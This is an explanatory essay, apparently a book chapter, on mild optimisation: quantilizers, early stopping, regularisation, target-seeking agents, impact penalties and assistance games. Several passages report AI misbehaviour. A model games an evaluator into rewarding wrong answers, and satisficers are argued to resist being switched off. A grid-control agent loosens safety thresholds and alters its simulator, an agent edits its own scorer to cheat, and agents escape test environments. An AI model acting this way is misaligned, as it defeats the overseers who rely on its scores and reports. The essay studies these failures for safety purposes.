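People who can't write a perfect proxy can still optimise an imperfect one less hard. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI told to paint one car pink. The AI should paint the car and stop, without trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score. A threshold on expected success, like the broomstick's 95 per cent, lets an agent stop there but doesn't ensure that it will, because extreme plans also pass the threshold. Researchers have therefore looked for rules that steer an agent away from extreme plans.

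### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed one such rule in 2015. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people already trust, such as the changes a city's engineers might make to a traffic signal. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the best fraction $q$. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

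With $q = 0.1$, a quantilizer could take 1,000 changes that engineers might make, rank them by predicted delay, and choose one of the best 100 at random. Holding one road at red all day might reduce mean delay more, but if no engineer would ever do that, the quantilizer won't choose it.

Taylor proved a limit on the harm this can do. Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the trusted distribution and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards all but a fraction $q$ of the distribution and scales up the rest, so $Q(a) \leq D(a)/q$. If $c(a) \geq 0$ is the harm that the proxy leaves out, then

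$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

Suppose one in 1,000 of the engineers' changes causes gridlock costing £100,000, an average of £100 per change. In the worst case, all the gridlock changes rank in the top tenth, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks one of them 1 time in 100 and the average harm rises to £1,000 per change, ten times the engineers' average. The bound holds however well a harmful action exploits the proxy.

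Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar bound. It returns one of $n$ sampled answers, so no answer becomes more than $n$ times as likely as before. Picking the best of ten answers therefore multiplies the expected hidden harm by at most ten. But for any given cap on how much more likely an action may become, a quantilizer gets the highest expected proxy score.

### How small should $q$ be?

A quantilizer with $q = 1$ copies the trusted distribution. Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that as $q$ approaches zero, the quantilizer picks the highest-scoring action that the distribution ever produces. It is then effectively a maximiser restricted to actions that somebody might have taken.

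If the trusted distribution causes an average hidden harm of $k$, the quantilizer's true result is at least its expected proxy score minus $k/q$. Suppose the time saved by the engineers' changes, as measured by the proxy, is spread evenly between 0 and 10 minutes, and $k$ is 0.2 minutes.

| $q$ | Expected proxy gain | Most hidden harm | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
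| 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.4 | 7.1 |
| 0.2 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| 0.02 | 9.9 | 10.0 | −0.1 |

The guarantee is best at $q = 0.2$. Lowering $q$ to 0.02 raises the proxy by less than a minute but adds up to nine minutes of hidden harm. Someone has to estimate $k$, which is difficult because $k$ is by definition the harm that the proxy doesn't measure.

### Where the guarantee is weak

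The bound offers little protection if a rare action is catastrophic. If one in a million trusted actions causes a disaster costing £10 billion, the trusted distribution already causes £10,000 of expected harm per action, and a 0.1-quantilizer may cause as much as £100,000. A few thousand past actions are too few to detect a one-in-a-million risk.

The risk also accumulates with repeated use. After 100 changes, the engineers in the gridlock example have about a 10 per cent chance of having caused gridlock, while the quantilizer may have a 63 per cent chance. The problem is worse if the harm comes from a combination of actions. Each decision can make an action ten times as likely, so ten decisions in a row can make a particular sequence $10^{10}$ times as likely. The quantilizer could then easily produce a sequence that the engineers almost never would.

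Choosing a whole plan at once would keep the factor at ten, but it requires a trusted distribution over whole plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but assumes that costs are independent.

The bound also assumes that the effects missing from the proxy are mostly bad. For example, engineers sometimes make a change that increases delay but prevents a fatal crash. A 0.1-quantilizer that ranks changes by delay would discard nearly all of these. *When to use quantilization* analyses other assumptions. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only copying the trusted distribution gives any guarantee. If hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits aren't, the best guarantee comes from either copying or maximising.

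The trusted distribution also has to stay trustworthy. A commenter on the post gave the example of teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores. A school that hires at random from the top tenth of teachers might do well at first, but once teachers know the rule, they may all teach to the test.

Quantilizers, however, partly avoid Armstrong's worry that a satisficer would turn itself into a maximiser. MIRI notes that a quantilizer won't hand its job to a maximiser if doing so is sufficiently unusual under the trusted distribution. This protection might weaken as following an optimiser's advice becomes more common. Boston's engineers already take suggestions from an optimisation program, so "do what the optimiser recommends" may soon be ordinary practice for an engineer.

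### Quantilizers in practice

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. One proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a program trained to maximise that reward made the robot lean until it fell over. The quantilizers learned from recordings of people doing the tasks, using only the recordings that scored best on the proxy.

The quantilizers beat the maximiser on all three tasks. Compared with copying all the recordings, a 0.01-quantilizer did much better on the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. With 380 recorded games, a 0.01-quantilizer would have had about four to learn from, so small values of $q$ can require a lot of data.

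*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) used a grid with one, two or four good tiles worth 0.9 each and a faulty tile that appeared to be worth 1 but was worth nothing. A standard learning agent spent almost all its time on the faulty tile. A quantilising agent earned a similar apparent reward and a much higher true reward, though its results varied more.

An agent that picks at random among the tiles that seem to be worth at least 0.9 still lands on the faulty tile some of the time. With four good tiles, this happens a fifth of the time and the true reward averages 0.72, while with one good tile it happens half the time and the average is 0.45.

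### Stopping early

Early stopping means ending the optimisation before the true objective has fallen far below its peak. The proxy keeps rising after that peak, so it can't be used to tell when to stop.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows how much it can matter when training stops. The researchers rewarded a language model for meeting written criteria and also scored it on a benchmark that training didn't use. On medical questions, the benchmark score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and averaged 28.2 per cent between steps 400 and 600, while the score on the training criteria climbed to 72 per cent. On science questions, the benchmark score fell from a peak of 67.5 per cent to an average of 50.4 per cent. Stopping at the peak would have avoided a loss of 3 points on medical questions and 17 on science questions.

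In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) calculate when to stop optimising for methods that sample several answers and choose among them. They use a batch of answers with both proxy and true scores. Their program, HedgeTune, finds the point where a little more optimisation would neither raise nor lower the average true reward. It can tune the number of answers, or soften the choice by picking each answer with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s}$, where $s$ is its proxy score. If three answers score 0, 0.5 and 1 and $\lambda$ is 2, their chances are 9, 24 and 67 per cent.

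In one experiment, the proxy was wrong only about the top 5 per cent of answers. Once there were about 50 answers to choose from, a well-tuned method that picked at random, favouring answers the proxy scored higher, still gave about 10 per cent more true reward than always taking the highest-scoring answer.

The method relies on a theorem that the average true reward has at most one turning point. Khalaf and colleagues state this for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which seems too broad. Suppose that answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy are good, as are those in the top 1 per cent, and the rest are worthless. The chance of getting a good answer rises from 41 per cent with one sample to 63 per cent with three, falls to 29 per cent with 25, and rises again to 99 per cent with 500, so it has two turning points. The theorem does hold for best-of-$n$ sampling if quality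 rises with the proxy score up to some point and falls after it, which is probably the more common case.

Early stopping also leaves the flaw in place. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to make an evaluator answer "Yes" to wrong solutions, and its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising. Stopping when accuracy on a validation set began to fall would have avoided the collapse, but the problem would have returned if training had resumed. Including known correct answers in 1 per cent of the evaluator's prompts was enough to keep training stable.

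### Staying close to a reference policy

Early stopping limits how far a policy moves by limiting how long it trains. Regularisation lets training continue but charges for the distance from a reference policy that people consider acceptable. The program maximises

$$J_{\tilde R}(\pi) - \lambda \cdot \text{distance}(\pi, \pi_{\text{base}}),$$

where $J_{\tilde R}(\pi)$ is the expected proxy reward and $\lambda$ sets the price of moving away. Marklund and colleagues' Goldilocks' Law says that a useful $\lambda$ exists for some proxy but not what it is.

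The result depends on how one measures distance. Chatbot developers usually penalise the KL divergence between the two policies' actions in each situation. *Correlated Proxies* proposes two changes.

One option is to compare the policies' occupancy measures, the paper's term for how often they visit each situation, as well as what they do there. A driver who keeps her foot on the brake while her car is stationary is acting normally at each moment, so only a measure that counts time spent on a motorway ramp would register that standing there for an hour is abnormal.

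The other approach is to replace KL divergence with $\chi^2$ divergence. This is the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{base}} - 1$ over the situations the new policy visits, where $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{base}}$ are how often the new policy and the reference policy visit a situation. A situation that has become 1,000 times as likely counts as about 6.9 in the KL average but 999 in the $\chi^2$ average. The $\chi^2$ version therefore penalises a policy much more for specialising in something the reference policy almost never does.

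The paper also proves a guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy, and let $G$ and $\tilde G$ be the gains in true and proxy reward, in standard deviations. Then

$$G \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.9 and a $\chi^2$ divergence of 1, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.375. If further training raises the proxy gain to 1 and the divergence to 4, the lower bound drops to −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

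The researchers tested the penalties on versions of the traffic, COVID and glucose tasks from Pan and colleagues, and on a chatbot. In the traffic task, the proxy was again mean speed and the true reward depended on commute times. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, using the best $\lambda$ for each penalty. Higher is better, which means closer to zero in the first three tasks.

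| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | COVID policy | Blood glucose (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| $\chi^2$ penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – |
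| $\chi^2$ penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

In the traffic task, optimising mean speed alone made the true reward 25 times worse than under the reference policy. Every penalty in the table prevented this. The $\chi^2$ penalty on occupancy achieved 84 per cent of the improvement gained by training on the true reward, and the usual KL penalty on actions achieved 70 per cent. The choice of penalty mattered more for glucose, where the penalties on actions brought no improvement over the reference policy. Giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in action, but it eventually takes a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

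None of the penalties came close to the best possible COVID policy, perhaps because that policy is very different from the reference policy. Regularisation seems better at preventing disasters than at finding unusual solutions.

These results are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the true reward to find the best $\lambda$. A developer who could do that freely would have less need of a proxy. The $\chi^2$ penalties worked over a wider range of $\lambda$ than the KL ones, which would help a developer who had to guess the value. The occupancy penalties need an extra neural network to estimate the distance. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, both ways of measuring distance are equivalent, so the table has no separate occupancy results. The researchers didn't train the chatbot on its true reward, because they found that enough optimisation could hack that reward too.

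### Targets in place of maxima

A designer can instead give an agent a target to hit. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) builds on work led by Jobst Heitzig on agents with "aspirations". Such an agent tries to make its expected result match a target, whereas a satisficer accepts any result above a threshold, including the maximum.

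Suppose that a traffic controller has a target of 30 seconds' mean delay, and that one plan would give 20 seconds and another 45. If the controller picks the first plan with probability 0.6, the expected delay is

$$0.6 \times 20 + 0.4 \times 45 = 30 \text{ seconds}.$$

With two criteria, such as delay and emissions, the agent can mix three plans whose results form a triangle around the target. After each step, it sets a new attainable target for the remaining steps. Dima and colleagues prove that their algorithm meets the original target in expectation.

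A target for average delay, such as 30 seconds, doesn't rule out extreme results, since a policy that randomly produced either empty roads or total gridlock could also meet it. But many policies can usually meet a target, whereas only a few maximise a score, so the designer has room to prefer cautious actions. Somebody still has to define caution, though, and an agent that minimised risk as far as possible would again be a maximiser.

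Homeostatic objectives take their name from the way a body regulates its temperature. Each quantity $x_i$ has a set point $t_i$, and the score falls as quantities move away from their set points:

$$U = -\sum_i w_i\,(x_i - t_i)^2.$$

Squaring the errors favours balance between the two groups. Suppose drivers and pedestrians both wait 40 seconds and both have a target of 30. A change that cuts the drivers' wait to 30 but raises the pedestrians' to 48 lowers the total from 80 to 78, so a program that minimises the total wait accepts it. The homeostatic program, with equal weights, rejects it because the sum of squared errors rises from 200 to 324.

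A maximiser with this score can still go too far. The expected squared error is the square of the average miss plus the variance, so the agent always gains by removing random variation, even when every quantity is on target on average. A powerful traffic controller, for example, might try to control when everyone leaves home. A designer could avoid this by accepting any value within a tolerance band, though the agent might then keep working to become more certain of staying inside it. In simulations by Pihlakas and Kuriakose, small language models with set points had the opposite problem and overshot them.

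### Do satisficers seek power?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has argued that giving up maximisation doesn't remove the tendency to seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes an example with three outcomes. Suppose an agent can reach two of them only by staying switched on, and gets the third by letting people switch it off.

The three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0, in one of six possible orders. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random between the outcomes worth 10 and 5. In two of the orders, both of these outcomes require staying on, so it always stays on. In the other four, it stays on half the time. Averaged over all six orders, it stays on two thirds of the time, as often as a maximiser does.

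Power keeps more outcomes open, so having it is better for more of the possible goals. This is also true for quantilizers. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the same kind of analysis to a quantilizer that gives every option equal weight in its trusted distribution.

This argument counts goals, so it needs careful interpretation. An agent that chose among the three outcomes at random would also stay on two thirds of the time, and so would one that always picked the worst. Designers also don't choose goals at random. The argument still shows that a threshold alone doesn't protect against power-seeking. A quantilizer's protection comes from a trusted distribution in which grabbing power is rare, and a distribution that weights all options equally doesn't provide that protection.

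### Penalising side effects

An impact penalty makes an agent pay for changing things it wasn't asked to change. One version, attainable utility preservation, compares each action with doing nothing. If $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could pursue some other goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, the agent maximises

$$R(s,a) - \lambda \sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|.$$

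The other goals can be arbitrary, because an action that greatly changes the agent's ability to pursue them, whether by destroying things or by acquiring power, probably has large effects on the world.

Suppose that retiming a signal earns 5 points and has an impact of 1, while demolishing a row of shops to widen the road earns 8 and has an impact of 6. With $\lambda = 1$, the agent retimes the signal, because 4 is more than 2. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it demolishes the shops, because 5 is more than 4.5.

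Arbital warns that an agent may try as hard as it can to reduce its measured impact, which will expose any flaw in the measure. For example, a controller penalised for changing the city's total traffic might cancel its improvement at one junction by causing a jam at another. Arbital therefore recommends a modest goal and an impact penalty, with mild optimisation of both.

### When should a refinement loop stop?

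The simplest stopping rule for a model that revises its own work is a fixed number of rounds. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, looked for a better one. They had three small commercial models rewrite programs to use less time and memory, and kept the best version so far. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost rose steadily.

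If a perfect score is worth $\beta$ dollars and a round costs $c$, another round is worthwhile only if

$$\beta \times \text{expected gain in score} > c.$$

Hammar and colleagues prove that when the expected gain shrinks as the score rises, the best policy is to stop once the score reaches a threshold that is the same in every round. If each round costs a cent and a perfect program is worth a dollar, the model should continue while it expects another round to raise the score by more than 0.01. If a perfect program is worth only ten cents, that cutoff rises to 0.1. On 50 new problems, this rule did better than fixed budgets of one to six rounds for every model and every value of $\beta$ they tried.

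The rule prevents wasted money but not reward hacking, because it relies on the score. The lookup table that passed 97 per cent of the visible tests for a compiler would have met a high threshold.

A program could also stop when the text stops changing. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), GPT-5.5 repeatedly revised the abstracts of machine learning papers and made most of its edits in the first few rounds. This method needs no evaluator, but a text can stop changing without being good. Letting the model decide when to stop isn't reliable either. Lee and colleagues found that most models stopped after three or four turns, although even the best was still scoring below 32 per cent.

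A rule that guards against over-optimisation needs evaluations separate from the reward. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a program that halts chatbot training when such evaluations diverge from the reward. In simulation, 98 per cent of the runs it flagged were cases of reward hacking, and it stopped only 1.5 per cent of healthy runs. A rule that stopped every run at a fixed point halted far too many healthy ones.

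The 98 per cent figure depends on how common reward hacking was in the simulation. If only 100 of 10,000 runs involved reward hacking, a detector with the same false alarm rate would wrongly stop about 150 healthy runs, so at most 40 per cent of its alarms would be correct. The developers haven't yet tested EvalStop on real training records.

The second measure also has to be independent. OpenAI's user trial of GPT-4o failed partly because it relied on the same kind of feedback as the training. Even an independent test loses some of its value if developers keep choosing whichever version scores best on it, because they are then optimising for the test too.

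### What each method needs in advance

| Method | What people need to know or have |
|---|---|
| Quantilizer | A trusted distribution of actions and an estimate of its hidden harm |
| Early stopping | A second measure that tracks the true objective |
| Regularisation | An acceptable reference policy and a suitable penalty strength |
| Aspirations and set points | Attainable targets and a good model of what actions do |
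| Impact penalty | A meaning for "doing nothing" and a measure of change |
| Fixed number of rounds | A rough idea of when gains level off |
| Halt on divergence | An independent evaluator and a tolerable rate of false alarms |

A city that wants better traffic signals could combine several methods of limiting optimisation, so that a fault in one doesn't have to cause a failure. Its existing timings are a reasonable reference policy, it can set targets for waiting times, and it can count accidents and pedestrian delays without giving those figures to the optimiser.

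The methods that rely on a safe baseline are much less useful when people want something they don't know how to do. If one in a billion of the research plans that scientists might propose would cure a particular cancer, a quantilizer needs a $q$ of about one in a billion to pick such a plan reliably. The bound then allows up to a billion times as much hidden harm as the scientists' own plans would be expected to cause. With a much larger $q$, the quantilizer is safer but will almost certainly not find the cure.

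## When is a changed objective an improvement?

Limiting optimisation can't repair a wrong objective. If a city told a controller to maximise mean speed and then found cars stranded on its ramps, it would want to score the controller differently. Some changes to an objective are corrections like this one. But an agent that edits its own scoring function may also present the edit as a correction, so people need a way to tell which changes really are corrections.

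### Learning the objective from people

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell think a machine should be uncertain about what people want and keep learning it from them, instead of having designers try to write down a final objective. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot share one reward function, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state of the world, their actions, and a parameter $\theta$ that represents what the human values. Only the human knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability for each possible $\theta$ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human.

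The robot always tries to maximise the human's reward, and only its estimate of that reward changes. If it sees the human make coffee every morning, it should learn to help her get coffee, without wanting any itself. An agent that protects its present goal would resist being given a new one, but this robot has a reason to welcome correction, because better information about the human's reward helps it maximise that reward.

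The paper's example about making paperclips and staples can be adapted to traffic. Suppose a controller routes lorries at night, and $\theta$ is the weight that residents give to quiet. They value a plan with speed score $v$ and quiet score $q$ at $(1-\theta)v + \theta q$. At first the controller treats every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Then it watches the residents schedule minor roadworks, where they can choose 2 points of speed, 2 points of quiet, or 1 of each. They choose the 2 points of quiet.

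| Night plan | Speed | Quiet | Expected value at first | Expected value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorries on residential streets | 90 | 0 | 45 | 22.5 |
| Half on each | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Lorries on the ring road | 0 | 90 | 45 | 67.5 |

Residents who thought only about the roadworks would choose quiet whenever $\theta$ was above 0.5, so the controller's average estimate of $\theta$ rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The controller then moves the lorries to the ring road without anyone having to rewrite its code.

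This could be an overreaction. If the true $\theta$ is 0.52, the mixed plan is worth 50 to the residents and the ring road only 46.8. They would do better to choose the compromise on the roadworks. They would lose 0.04 points, but the controller would learn that they care about both things almost equally, which would gain them 3.2 points later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best behaviour in an assistance game can include this kind of teaching.

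The controller can also draw the wrong conclusion from the residents' choices. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that a robot's beliefs depend on the human's entire policy, because the policy determines what each action is evidence for. If the residents chose the quiet roadworks only because that contractor was free, the controller would wrongly treat their choice as evidence of how much they mind noise.

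Researchers have solved large assistance games with deep reinforcement learning, according to *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026), but guarantees are more recent. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games that repeat. Over $T$ rounds, the human and the assistant together earn at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. The shortfall per round therefore shrinks slowly, and cutting it to a tenth takes about ten thousand times as many rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, given a standard assumption about computational complexity.

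In the model, the human's preferences may change from round to round, but the whole sequence of preferences must be fixed before play begins. If preferences can respond to earlier rounds, learning is provably subject to fundamental limits.

### When feedback misleads

In a city with many residents, some can gain by misleading the controller. Suppose lorries must use either Ash Street, where their noise does 3 points of harm a night, or Elm Street, where it does 5. A controller that minimises total harm should choose Ash Street. But if Ash Street's residents claim a harm of 10, it chooses Elm Street, and the real harm rises from 3 to 5.

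Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study this problem in a setting where people reveal their preferences by acting on them. They ask how far having to make a bad choice discourages people from lying. Ash Street's residents lose nothing by lying in a survey, but they might be less willing to lie if they had to drive the long way home for a month to be believed.

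*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more basic objection. An assistance game has to assume that a person has a utility function, and represents uncertainty only about which one it is. The playground managers whom Simon studied in Milwaukee had no exchange rate between maintenance and supervised play. A controller that observed them would still produce an estimate of $\theta$, possibly with high confidence.

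### Preferences that respond to the system

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, drop the assumption that a person's preferences stay the same. In their main example, a recommendation system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first showing is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a believer, and each later one is worth +100. If the system adds up the rewards as Bob feels them at the time,

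$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

it does best by converting him, provided it has at least three steps in which to do so.

Using his original preferences $\theta_0$ at every step removes the incentive to convert him. But this can lock in whatever a person wanted at the start. For example, a therapy chatbot that learned its objective from a man with unhealthy patterns of thought might keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose preferences count, including these two. Each one either rewards undesirable influence or is so cautious that it would have the system do nothing in many settings.

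A traffic controller that learns from each month's complaints could have Bob's problem. It could route lorries past bedrooms until the people who mind most have moved away or given up complaining, and the drop in complaints would then support its choice.

But suppose a city closes a shopping street to cars, and the shopkeepers hate the change at first but later like it. With suitable numbers, this case is mathematically the same as Bob's, yet many people would call the closure a good decision. Carroll and colleagues also point out that changing the story can change our judgement without changing the mathematics. If so, no formula that uses only the rewards can reliably separate a legitimate change in preferences from manipulation. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

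### Updating the objective during use

These objections don't favour a fixed objective, since it can't respond to any new information. Marklund and colleagues, whose theorem concerns objectives fixed in advance, describe three ways learning preferences during use would reduce the burden of getting the objective right at the start. The designer can give feedback as she watches the agent act. The agent can ask her about outcomes it is unsure of. It may also learn what she wants directly from the environment.

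Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that loosens an electricity grid's safety thresholds to reduce the number of outages. Asking an engineer first would take a few minutes, and the agent might not even need to ask, because the existence of the thresholds suggests that somebody wanted them. Feedback afterwards is much less useful, because it might arrive only after a blackout, and the agent has also altered the simulator whose results would have warned the engineer. They leave open when continual updating would avert a catastrophe.

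### Searching without a goal

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who study evolutionary computation, object to fixed objectives for a different reason. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), they propose that most ambitious objectives "do not illuminate a path to themselves". A program that accepts only changes that bring it closer to its goal may reject the strange intermediate steps it needs.

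They tested this in simulated mazes. A program evolved neural networks that steered a robot, keeping the networks with high scores and varying them. In one version, a network scored more highly the closer its robot finished to the exit. In the other, called novelty search, the exit played no part in the score, which was the average distance from the robot's final position $x$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours among the final positions of other robots, past and present:

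$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i).$$

A third version chose networks at random. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the exit.

| Maze | Search for the exit | Search for novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

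Even in the medium maze, searching for the exit took 56,334 trials on average, about three times as many as the 18,274 for novelty search. The hard maze has dead ends that lead close to the exit, and the program searching for the exit got stuck in them. Novelty search didn't reward sending another robot into the same dead end, so its robots went on to other parts of the maze.

Novelty search lost its advantage when the researchers removed the two walls, because robots could then find endless new places to stop outside the maze. Its performance also depends on what counts as new. When the program recorded only each robot's final distance from the exit, instead of its final position, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs.

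These results show that a bad proxy can be worse than none, but not that the goal itself was harmful. Straight-line distance is misleading in a maze, and the remaining distance along the corridors would have been a much better score. But the designer would have to know the route to calculate it, and Lehman and Stanley's point is that nobody knows the route to an ambitious goal. The true objective also stayed the same, since the researchers still counted a run as successful only if a robot reached the exit. Other changes to the proxy can also help. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) reports that splitting an objective into parts and selecting on each part separately can solve deceptive problems without explicitly rewarding variety.

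### Open-endedness and control

Researchers on open-endedness would like systems to keep producing new things indefinitely. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define a system as open-ended for a particular observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable. Let $\ell(t, T)$ be the observer's error in predicting the system's $T$th product after seeing the first $t$. The products are novel if, for any $t$ and any $T > t$, some later product $T'$ is harder to predict:

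$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)].$$

They are learnable if seeing more of them always helps, so that for $t < t' < T$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t', T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)].$$

A television showing random noise fails the first condition because, once a viewer has learned the statistics of the noise, nothing it shows later is more surprising. A television that someone keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the second because the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

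Open-endedness in this sense doesn't require a changing objective. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as open-ended for human observers, although its objective in self-play training was always just to win. They also warn that open-ended systems often have no well-defined objective that a person could modify, and that such systems are increasingly unpredictable by design.

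The definition of open-endedness offers a little protection. If people can no longer understand what a system produces, it is no longer learnable, and therefore no longer open-ended, for them. But a program that invented ever more poisonous molecules could still be learnable, so the definition doesn't rule out harmful systems.

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a tension between creativity and control. It distinguishes the experimenter's ideal objective, the explicit incentives that drive the search, and the incentives of the agents the search produces. In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive is nearly always a direct translation of the ideal objective. In open-ended search, it is often a guess about which conditions will lead to something good, which makes the results harder to steer.

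Their main example is biological evolution, which selects only for survival and reproduction but produced people who use birth control and care about justice. They argue that nearly everything of moral worth came from people going beyond what evolution selected for, so it may even be desirable for artificial agents to do the same.

The example is less encouraging from the designer's point of view. People approve of having moved away from evolution's criterion because they judge by human values. An artificial agent that moved away from its objective might also approve of the change, because it would judge the new goal by the values it had at the time. Its approval would be poor evidence that the change was an improvement. Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim to have resolved this tension, and they offer few confident recommendations.

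### Telling a correction from drift

If people cannot tell from the mathematics or the agent's own opinion whether a change is a correction, they have to look at how the change was made and what happened afterwards. Four checks seem useful, and the table applies them to a city council that changes its traffic target from speed to safety and to a traffic-control agent that rewrites its own scoring function.

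| Check | The city | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the change? | An elected council, in public | Only the agent |
| Does anyone still report the old measure? | Yes, mean speed appears beside serious injuries | Only if the old scorer still runs somewhere |
| Does an outside check agree? | Hospital records can be compared with police figures | Tests that the agent can't edit may disagree |
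| Can people reverse it? | Easily for signal timings, less so for rebuilt junctions | Yes for the code, if they kept a copy |

Suppose that in the year after the change, mean speed in the city falls from 30 to 27 km/h and serious injuries fall from 60 to 48. Reporting both figures lets residents weigh slower travel against fewer injuries, but it doesn't prove that the change was an improvement. The difference of 12 injuries has a standard error of about 10 from chance alone, so the council needs more data. Injuries might also have fallen because fewer people dared to walk, so the injury count is another proxy and needs its own checks.

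The agent's edit could be right, so its case is less clear than the table suggests. Suppose that 13 of the city's 100 sensors are broken and report no delay, while the other 87 report an average of 46 seconds. The scorer gives a mean delay of 40 seconds. Excluding the broken sensors would correct the objective, even though the agent's score would get worse. If the agent instead excluded the 13 busiest junctions, it would be cheating, but it might describe either edit as removing bad data. An engineer who still has the old scorer and the full sensor records can easily tell the two edits apart. It is safest for the agent to propose the edit and the engineer to make it, which adds only a short wait when the agent is right.

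None of the checks is enough alone. Authorisation shows that a change is legitimate, but people can authorise a mistake, as OpenAI did when it approved the reward signals behind GPT-4o's flattery. Authorisation also means less if the system has already influenced the people giving it, so ideally they should decide before the system can act on the new objective.

An old measure can also mislead. A fall in mean speed doesn't count against the new objective if speed was the wrong target, and the grid agent's outage count would improve while the risk of a blackout grew. The old way of measuring and the data behind it have to survive, not just the name of the score.

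An outside check is probably the best evidence that a change has worked, provided the optimiser can't affect it. But hospital records can show only whether injuries fell, not whether that was worth giving up three km/h. Being able to reverse a change gives people time to use the other checks, but it doesn't show that the change is good. It also has limits, since restoring the old code won't undo an accident.

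Novelty search has no old target to report, so the checks have to apply to what the search produces. Ecoffet and colleagues note that open-ended search is usually too expensive to run in the real world, so practical systems would train in simulation and then transfer to reality. That transfer is a natural point for people to inspect a result and reject it if necessary. For example, a city could let a program try thousands of strange traffic-signal plans in a simulator and require its engineers to approve any plan before it is used on the street. This works only if the program stays inside the simulator, and the agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests in July 2026 show that developers can't take this for granted.
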